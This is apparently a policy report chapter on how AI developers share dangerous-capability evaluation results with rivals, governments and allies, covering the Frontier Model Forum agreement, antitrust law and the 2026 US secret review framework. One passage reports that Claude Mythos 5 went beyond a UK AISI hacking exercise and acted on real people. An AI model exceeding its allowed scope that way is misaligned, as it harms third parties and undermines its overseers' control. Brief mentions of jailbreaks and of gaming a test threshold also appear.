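AI Frontiers proposed two levels of access to models. New users would get a model that refuses to give detailed instructions for manipulating the most dangerous pathogens. Researchers who showed that their work was legitimate could have these filters removed.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) focused on biological AI models, which work with material such as genetic and protein sequences. It asked the US government to prevent the release of "highly sensitive biological data" for training these models, while giving legitimate researchers access. It also called for tools to detect whether a developer had used such data.

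There is some evidence that leaving data out of training can help. The developers of ESM3, a protein design model, compared versions trained with and without certain viral data. The version without the data was worse at predicting how changes would affect viral proteins, but it still worked well on other proteins. However, if the missing data are public, another developer can add them back.

Restrictions are therefore likely to be more useful for unpublished data. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note that researchers have collected many biological sequences, but that a shortage of data on what those sequences do still limits models. Keeping the most hazardous new measurements out of public databases could delay a dangerous model, while hiding well-known sequences would achieve little.

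Pannu and colleagues also warn that controlling scientific information is very difficult, both practically and legally. They recommend focusing first on abilities that could lead to pandemics. A toxin can kill many people, but it does not spread between people.

It can be hard to publish a biological model's useful abilities while keeping its dangerous ones secret. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives the example of a model that predicts which new variants of a pathogen will evade existing vaccines. The model's score on this task measures how well it could help someone either design a better vaccine or defeat the current one, so a developer that publishes the score to advertise the first use also reveals the second.

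### Whether vetted access has worked

The United States already vets people who handle dangerous pathogens through its Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer them. Gottron and Shea suggested that this vetting system could be a model for restricting information. But vetting does not stop every insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist with legitimate access to anthrax at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Information is also harder to guard than a pathogen, because a reader can copy a file without anything going missing.

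Human genetic data are a closer comparison. NIH runs a database that lets researchers study people's genetic records after a committee approves their request. Its long use shows that vetting can work for large numbers of researchers in many countries. However, the vetting is mainly meant to protect privacy, and the database's controls may not be strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

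The bird flu dispute also included two small examples of vetted access. People at the WHO meeting read the unpublished papers under tight security, and foreign experts at the board's second meeting returned their copies. No leak from either meeting seems to have been reported. This approach suits advisers who need to read something once, but would not suit a researcher who needs to work with the data for months.

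The arrangement for the Microsoft study comes closest to what the board wanted in 2012. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the restricted data and code, sorted by hazard level. Applicants explain who they are and why they need the material, experts review their requests, and approved users agree to conditions. The restrictions can be relaxed if the material becomes less dangerous.

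IBBIS had a much easier task than US officials had in 2012. The researchers could make arrangements before publication, the journal accepted them, and the main users were specialists in DNA screening, whereas the flu papers were potentially useful to surveillance laboratories worldwide. The IBBIS scheme shows that vetted access to hazardous biological information is possible, but it has only been running publicly since late 2025, too short a time to show that it can prevent leaks.

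Outsiders will also struggle to judge such a scheme if they never learn how it is working. GAO found that the US health department told other federal bodies about the risks of its higher-risk pathogen projects and how it reduced those risks, but did not share this information more widely. Some department officials supported giving the public general information about its reviews. An organisation that controls access to biological data could publish the number of applications, refusals and known breaches each year without revealing any of the data.

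## Sharing with other AI developers

A developer's rivals can often make better use of its evaluation results than anyone else, because they are building similar models. The results help them mainly as a warning. If one company's model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory step, a rival's next model may be able to do the same within months, and the rival can test for that before release. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in 2026 that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but now led by only four to six. The gaps between the leading US companies are probably even shorter, so a warning that takes six months to arrive may be useless.

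Sharing results can also help rival developers improve their tests. A company that found no dangerous ability in its model may learn that another company got a much higher score from a similar model by giving it better tools. The first company should then repeat its test before telling anyone that its model is safe.

The third benefit is that developers learn about flaws their models share. A jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards, often works on several competing companies' models. Each company can fix only its own models, so whoever finds the jailbreak has to tell the others, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.

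### The agreement of March 2025

The main channel for sharing with other developers is a voluntary agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. During that time, the Forum also held trial briefings to tell researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

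Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security purposes. A May 2026 brief from the Forum lists nine such purposes, including better evaluations, stronger safeguards and plans for responding to incidents. A company could therefore use a rival's finding to design a new biology test, but not to make its model better at biology.

The Forum has not published the agreement itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) noted that very few details of how the exchange works were public. Outsiders don't know how many people at each company can read the material, how long they must keep it confidential, or what happens to a member that misuses it. Since the agreement is voluntary, a member that finds a dangerous ability can presumably choose not to report it.

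### What members have exchanged

| Category | What it covers | Public evidence of an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data and other ways to defeat a model's safeguards | Collections of jailbreaks, and the early briefings on Anthropic's findings |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the people responsible | The early briefings on OpenAI's reports, and a press report about the copying of models |
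| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or let a model act autonomously | A general statement that members have shared such information |

A Frontier Model Forum progress update from February 2026 says in general terms that members had shared the information the agreement covers. Its specific examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The update also says that the agreement helped the Forum develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use prompts", questions that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. These resources might draw on members' capability findings, but the update does not mention any such findings.

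The May brief calls the first year's results "promising" and says they led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe any. In June, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that the Forum had successfully established the channel. His written testimony, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, mostly explains the channel's purpose and how the government could help. None of these documents gives an example of one company warning another about a dangerous capability.

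So the results are clearest for vulnerabilities. The public record is weakest for capabilities of concern, the category that would include most dangerous capability evaluations. Secrecy could explain some of this, because publishing an example might draw attention to a hazard. But the Forum could publish how many findings members shared in each category, and how many of the six companies contributed, without much risk.

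The Frontier Model Forum's other statements describe plans. In February it intended to try sharing information with companies outside its membership and to build channels with governments, and in May it was still working on both. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists no later update.

### Competition law

US antitrust law makes companies cautious about talking to their rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

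Felstead thinks that most safety collaboration, including testing one another's models and sharing incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge, but companies can't be sure in advance. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for advice about a specific plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months. In-house lawyers are therefore unwilling to let researchers simply contact their counterparts at another company.

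An evaluation result can contain commercially sensitive information even if nobody discusses prices. A test of an unreleased model shows that the model exists, roughly how good it is and perhaps when it will go on sale. The holder can reduce the legal risk of sharing the result by removing the model's name, release date and intended customers. Another developer rarely needs these details to test its own model.

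The legal risk is greater if the companies also agree on what to do about the result. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a dangerous capability test stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. This raises little legal difficulty if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but a court might see a contract to stop together as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Having an independent auditor run the tests and tell everyone when to stop might be legally safer, though still risky. A developer that only wants to warn its rivals should therefore keep the warning separate from any discussion of delaying products.

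### The proposed exemption

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about certain AI security risks, including the risk that a model helps with biological or cyber weapons. The exemption would also cover agreements to delay or limit a model to reduce those risks, if the companies first notified the Justice Department in writing.

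The exemption would not cover exchanges of price or cost information. A company relying on it would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons, and a recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. Cautious lawyers might still hesitate, because a company would have to prove all this after being sued. Just Security supports the bill in an article by members of an institute that gave the sponsors input on the bill.

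Joint delays are much more controversial than information sharing. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction to a proposed coordinated slowdown. The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint delay could protect the largest companies from competition, but it is a much weaker argument against letting a company tell its rivals that a model has failed a test.

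Congress had considered the idea before the dispute grew. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed an exemption at all. Guidance from the two agencies on information sharing alone would be quicker than a law and probably easier to agree on, but it would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

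### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Even with an antitrust exemption, developers would have several other reasons not to share information. The May brief says that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Elicitation techniques and private tests are expensive to develop, and a promise to use them only for safety is hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned a better way to get a model to plan experiments will still know it when working on a product.

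Sharing a finding also creates a dated record that the company knew about a danger. If somebody later used the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could ask a court for that record. The recipient would also face legal risk, because it could hardly claim that nobody had warned it. The July bill deals only with antitrust law. It would keep notices to the Justice Department out of public records, but it would not stop a court from ordering companies to hand over what they had told one another.

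Companies may also worry that telling a rival about a problem will oblige them to report it to a regulator. The Forum recommends designing sharing arrangements so that participation does not accidentally trigger such a duty. That would encourage openness between companies, but companies should not be able to use these arrangements to avoid reporting a serious incident. Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what export controls allow companies to share, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency.

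### Developers outside the Forum

Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup or smaller company is a member of the Forum. Reflection AI, whose open-weight Beam model did well on the virology test, is also missing from the list of six. A small company may have fewer biology and security specialists, so it may need other developers' findings more than a large one does. It may also have less to offer in return and less money to protect what it receives.

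Chinese developers are the hardest to share results with. Some release powerful open-weight models, so a warning before release could be especially valuable to them. But US companies accuse several of them of copying American models, and export controls may forbid sending them technical details. The July bill lists the theft or copying of AI by China as one of the risks that companies could work together to prevent.

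Publishing only the headline finding avoids some of these difficulties. If a US developer announces that models at a certain level can give substantial help with laboratory work, a developer in Beijing can decide to run its own tests without seeing the US company's transcripts or elicitation methods. A jailbreak that affects both companies' models would still need a private report.

### The exchange about copied models

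In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and the companies object when rivals do this in violation of their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

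Meserole later gave Congress a more limited account, which Just Security quotes. He said member companies had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Both accounts can be true if the companies have shared signs of copying but have not planned a joint response.

This exchange shows that companies can use the channel to share information about a current threat, but it offers little evidence about whether they would share unfavourable safety findings. A company that reports copying appears as the victim and benefits if its rivals block the same accounts, because the copied models compete with all of them. If it reports a dangerous ability in its own model, it reveals a problem with its product and may get nothing in return. If companies were slow to cooperate when they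 all stood to gain, they will probably be slower when one of them has to admit a failure.

There is no public example of a developer telling its rivals about a bad result before telling the public, but two cases come somewhat close. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which gave each company a chance to find faults in a rival's product. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the companies focused on models already released to the public, perhaps because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. The same two companies jointly announced the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, but those weaknesses were in other people's systems.

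### Lessons from cybersecurity exchanges

Companies in banking, power and other industries have shared information about cyberattacks for more than two decades through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). A bank that detects an attack can send other members the attacker's internet addresses or a fingerprint of the malicious software so they can block the attack.

Sharing information about cyber threats once raised the same antitrust worries. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of this kind. Companies still felt uncertain, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, which exempts such sharing from antitrust law. Some information about attacks on AI models may already qualify, but a finding that a model is good at virology does not look like cyber threat information.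 The news site ArcaMax also reported that political objections had held up a long-term renewal of the law, so a company would need to check that it is in force before relying on it.

The Department of Homeland Security built an automated exchange under the 2015 law, but even with legal protection, far more organisations signed up to receive information than to provide it. A hypothetical example shows why this is likely among AI developers too. Suppose each of six companies has one bad finding a year. A company that shares its finding loses 5 units through embarrassment and lost advantage, while each of the other five gains 3 units. If everyone shares, each company gains 15 units and loses 5, for a net gain of 10. But a company that stays silent while the others share gains the full 15.

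The group could expel members that never contribute. This works only if the other members can tell whether a silent company is withholding results or has found nothing. Expulsion would also stop warnings from reaching a company whose models might be dangerous. A better option would be for an outside evaluator who has seen each company's results to confirm that the company has shared the important ones.

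Companies usually have less to lose from sharing information in cybersecurity. An attacker's internet address reveals little about the bank that reports it, whereas an evaluation result describes the developer's own product. Cybersecurity's information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are therefore a good model for sharing information about threats and jailbreaks, but a weaker one for capabilities of concern.

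Some researchers want a dedicated centre for AI. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes one that would have explicit legal protection and include developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. It criticises the Forum's agreement for lacking both that protection and government participation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that a single professional body could be far more effective than separate efforts, provided participants see real benefits. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels because trusted relationships take time to build. A new centre for the same six companies would add little unless it also changed their reasons for not sharing.

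*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a standards authority modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates US stockbrokers. Such an authority could make binding rules that require members to tell one another when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and could punish members that don't.

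## Sharing with governments and between allies

A government can act on an evaluation result in ways a rival developer can't. It can order its own agencies to replace vulnerable software, warn hospitals and banks, stockpile protective equipment, or press a developer to delay a release. If it keeps the result to itself, its allies may know less about an American model than the developer's competitors do.

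Governments learn about dangerous capabilities in two main ways. Under a testing agreement, a developer gives officials access to a model, and they run their own evaluations. Under a reporting law, the developer runs the evaluations and tells officials what it found.

### Testing agreements and reporting duties

The US testing centre, CAISI, has had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and updated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). UK AISI has similar arrangements with leading developers. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, and most of the detailed terms are not public.

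These agreements can give officials more access than ordinary customers get. When UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, it used a version without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Such a test shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

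The European Union relies mainly on reports from developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and most of the large developers do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Each signatory gives the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report includes evaluation results, sample inputs and outputs, and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 working days late if the company sends an interim version at once. Companies must also send a first report on any serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

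California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

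| Channel | Recipient | What the recipient gets | When | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | US Commerce Department testers | The model | Before and after release, if the developer agrees | Terms mostly unpublished |
| UK AISI agreements | British government testers | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Before and after release, if the developer agrees | Terms mostly unpublished, though the institute publishes some findings |
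| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | The developer's model report and incident reports | By market release; 2 to 15 days for a first incident report | Officials must protect trade secrets and security information |
| California law | The public | A summary of risk assessments | At release | The developer may redact it but must explain why |
| California law | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | 15 days or 24 hours for incidents; usually quarterly for internal risks | Exempt from the state's public records law |
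| US order of June 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other federal agencies | The model, which officials assess with a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Test and threshold are classified |

Officials who have access to the model can choose their own questions and put more effort into elicitation than the developer did. With only a report, they depend on the developer's honesty and skill. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model for its own evaluation, but if the developer's report arrives on the day of release, the Commission has no time to do this beforehand. The California law has the advantage that its quarterly summaries cover models that a developer uses internally and may never sell.

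None of these arrangements requires the US federal government, the UK, the EU or California to tell the others what it has learned, so a developer that wants all four to know has to tell each of them.

Sharing results with governments adds readers quickly. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking, as in the illustrative rule for adding recipients, one government office with 20 readers creates about a 10% chance of a leak, and four such offices create about a 33% chance. A developer can't refuse to submit a report that the law requires, but it can put the most hazardous passages in a separate file and ask each office to name the few people who will open it.

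Officials may also have to disclose documents under public records laws. The 2015 US law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats has become unreliable. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and then extended it only for short periods, according to a court filing by the American non-profit Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

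Developers may face a new federal duty to report security incidents involving their models. President Donald Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that they must do so, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Incident reports cover harm or near misses, so they are a poor substitute for telling officials in advance that a model has a dangerous ability.

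### The June 2026 order, step by step

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that brought the NSA into the testing of AI models. The text is short, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints it in full. It gave several departments 60 days to set up the following process:

1. **Classified benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, among others, develop a secret process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also set the threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model".
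2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The terms must deal with confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
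4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who else gets early access. The aim is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The length was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

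The process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model's ability to guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work would not make it a covered frontier model. The developer could still offer the model to CAISI for testing under the older agreements.

Under the order, officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they have no deadline and no duty to explain a decision. A developer might learn that its model is above the threshold without learning which tasks the model completed, which its engineers would need to know to improve the safeguards. President Obama's 2009 rules on secrecy let people with authorised access challenge a classification, but a company whose staff have no clearances can't use that procedure.

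The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. The firm also warns that a foreign developer's home government may object if the company gives its model to an American signals intelligence agency.

Before a participating developer hands over its model, it should settle which of its employees can see the result, whether they will get scores or only a yes or no, and whether it may still discuss its own test results with other governments. A developer's own evaluation does not become a state secret just because the government has run a similar one, but a nondisclosure agreement could limit what the developer says about either.

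### How voluntary the process is

The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. The government still has its other powers, and it used one of them almost immediately.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never used export controls this way before. Mythos 5 came back first, for a group of trusted partners who were not publicly named, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

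Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating who got access, but the White House called participation voluntary. Both descriptions may be accurate in a narrow sense. No law seems to require participation, but a company that has watched the government take a rival's models offline in an afternoon will think hard before refusing a request.

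These early-access lists are trusted networks, and the government now has a large say in who joins them. It may know better than a developer which electricity company or regional hospital would cause the most harm if it failed. But it hasn't published the selection criteria or the members' names. A water company that would benefit from early access can't tell whether officials have considered it or whom to ask. The WMD Commission described the same weakness in 2005 when it recommended a catalogue of the information that small groups of intelligence officials held.

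### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day the White House met with industry to discuss it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that US allies would have to guess how the process worked.

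*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmark and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. An official defended not publishing the framework by saying that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials were in effect applying need to know to a document they had not classified, without giving the public a specific reason.

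Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to press reports that Protect Democracy summarises, it covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could endanger national security, though it doesn't clearly define either part of that description. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review. During the review, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment with a log of every user, and even the developer's employees would have restricted access.

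The access log is a good idea, given how long Snowden and Teixeira went undetected. Spreading the review over several agencies is riskier because each agency adds readers and administrators.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) pointed out that Chinese developers kept advancing while the new oversight applied to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a review before release would be worth more for open models than for closed ones. The government may have wanted to avoid discouraging American open models, or may have thought the review would be pointless if foreign ones were not covered.

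The companies that could see the framework included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview mostly left out smaller companies and open-source developers. A small developer close to the threshold has to plan its release without knowing what the review involves, while its largest competitors have read the rules.

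### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent freedom-of-information requests to four federal bodies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal basis, and for the same information about the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. It did not ask for test questions or any model's results.

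The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it lacked the staff and money to search faster. The science office said the request had to be submitted another way, and the other two had not acknowledged it within ten days. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced a lawsuit filed on 1 September. The group asked the court to order the agencies to release whatever they could by the end of September.

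The group argued that the records would lose much of their value if they came later. New models were already going through the review, Congress was debating the legal protections the clearinghouse depended on, and California's legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal rules. The group is an advocate with a low opinion of the administration, but its point about timing is sound, because if the public sees the rules a year late, it can't influence the releases already made under them.

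A week later, more than two dozen organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but insisted that the standards, requirements, structure and operational details should be public. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies.

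The dispute continued into the autumn. Agencies released redacted records, the press reported in November that the government had refused to disclose the framework, and senators raised the matter in a letter.

### Whether the test should be classified

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that tests related to national security may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. The case for keeping the tests themselves secret is strong. Publishing the tasks would show adversaries which attacks the NSA thinks AI might soon carry out, and it would spoil later tests. Some tasks may also rely on unpatched software flaws.

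A foreign intelligence service could also use a list of the models that passed the threshold to identify those most worth stealing, possibly before their developers had announced them. A developer that knew exactly where the threshold was could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid the review.

The case against secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in the evaluations. Poor elicitation may understate a model's ability, for instance, or unrealistic tasks may overstate it. Outside researchers regularly catch such errors in published evaluations. If the NSA's benchmark has an error like this, officials might release a dangerous model early or hold back a harmless one, and the public would see only the decision. Secrecy would also make it harder to notice if officials favoured one company over its rivals.

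Most of this conflict disappears if officials treat the parts of the process separately, as the Frontier Model Forum does for biological evaluations. One possible division is:

| Part of the process | Main danger in publishing it | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Shows adversaries what the NSA expects, and spoils the test | Testers and cleared outside reviewers |
| Exact threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Testers, cleared outside reviewers and selected allies |
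| A model's scores on each task | Shows attackers where the model is strongest | The model's developer, on secure terms, and selected allies |
| The fact that a model is covered | Marks it as a target for theft | Developer at once, the public at release |
| Rules and timetable of the 30-day review | Little | Public |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Little | Public |
| Names of trusted partners | Shows thieves who has early access | Congress, with the public told later |

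To get an outside check on a classified test, the government could give clearances to a few independent experts, let them examine the benchmark, and publish a short statement on whether it measures what officials say it does. Anthropic did something similar in November 2026 when it showed its work on lattices to outside cryptographers before publication. The statement would be more credible if the experts could publish their disagreements, because in the bird flu dispute outsiders could not tell how much a classified briefing had influenced the vote.

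Publishing a timetable or a procedure for choosing partners probably wouldn't reveal anything about the test, though that possibility is the strongest objection to publishing the rules. If a particular sentence would reveal something, officials could remove it and publish the rest.

### The request to keep models from British testers

UK AISI had tested each of Anthropic's new models before release until September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic's announcement said only a set of US organisations could use the model.

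On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York two days before the Politico report.

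A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access to Anthropic's models, unless the policy was very new or US officials had always received models first without anyone noticing a delay.

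The stated reason is somewhat persuasive. A model that is very good at finding flaws might find them in US government software, and the model is easier to steal if more places hold it. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software as American ones. If the Americans start patching a month before the British learn of the problem, the delay helps protect American systems but leaves British ones exposed for longer.

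It also deprived the United States of a second opinion. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 with a hacking exercise on a simulated network that was connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published a report on this in August, and in October Anthropic published its own analysis alongside a further report from the institute.

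The British test found a problem that a more restricted set-up might have missed, and the institute told the public. Critics could still use the incident to argue against British testing, since it happened on the institute's systems and the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, which it no longer does as standard practice. British reports were especially valuable in 2026 because the White House had reportedly told CAISI to pause its own public reports, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes.

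Britain's loss of access seems to have been brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters account of the report, said representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The evidence for the reversal is therefore one newspaper's report, and it is unclear whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1 or on what terms.

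### Depending on an ally's permission

The public part of the dispute lasted 17 days, from the Politico report to the Telegraph's. If access did resume, Britain lost perhaps one round of tests. That is a small loss, but it shows how weak the institute's position is. Its access depended on voluntary promises by two foreign companies, and their own government could suspend those promises with a request. UK AISI was in this position despite its expertise and funding. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

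If the institute can't test a model before release, it can usually do so afterwards, when anyone can buy access. This doesn't work when only American organisations can use the model, as happened with Mythos 5.1. So an ally is most likely to lose access to the models it most needs to understand, those that developers and the US government consider too dangerous for general sale.

Access can also come too late to be useful, even if nobody refuses it. If the US government takes its full 30 days and the developer releases the model right after, the British have no time to test it before release. If Meserole's estimate of a four-to-six-month US lead is right, 30 days is between a sixth and a quarter of the time before a foreign model might have similar abilities. The British would not have to wait if both governments tested the model at the same time. This would put the model in two places at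 once, but the Americans could reduce that risk by letting British staff work on a US-run system.

A government could instead make access a legal condition of selling a model in its country. The EU comes closest to this, because its rules apply to any developer that enters its market, and the AI Act allows large fines. Britain could pass a similar law, but such laws give a government little power over models that developers don't sell in its country. The EU's Code of Practice allows developers to redact information when their own countries' national security laws require it, so a US secrecy order could still keep the most important part of a result from European officials.

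A government can also share a result without sharing the model. The United States could have kept Mythos 5.1 at home and told the British what it had found, with advice on which systems to protect first, but there is no public sign that it did. Something similar happened with the cryptographic weaknesses that December, which Britain's NCSC heard about through classified channels. Intelligence services have long practice in passing on a conclusion while protecting the sources and methods behind it.

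An ally that has only the result of an American test can't check whether US officials elicited the model's capabilities well, or test for something that matters more in Britain than in the United States. But getting the result before release is much better than getting the model afterward. A written agreement between the two governments could set a maximum delay for access to models, and require the US to share the headline finding and any urgent advice when it withholds a model for longer. In return, Britain could promise to do the same for anything its own tests find first.

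Dependence may also affect what the institute publishes. An official who knows that Washington can cut off access may soften a report that would embarrass an American company, or delay it until after the next model has arrived. There is no evidence that UK AISI has done this, and as access returned, the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Still, readers who rely on the institute's reports should check when it received the model and whether the developer or the US government had any say in what it published.

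## Access for outside evaluators and researchers

UK AISI needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. So do private evaluators and academics, who usually have less bargaining power. Besides the model, outside evaluators need access to the developer's internal test results, training records and staff, because much of what the developer knows about the model's dangers can only be learned from them.

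### Why access to the model is not enough

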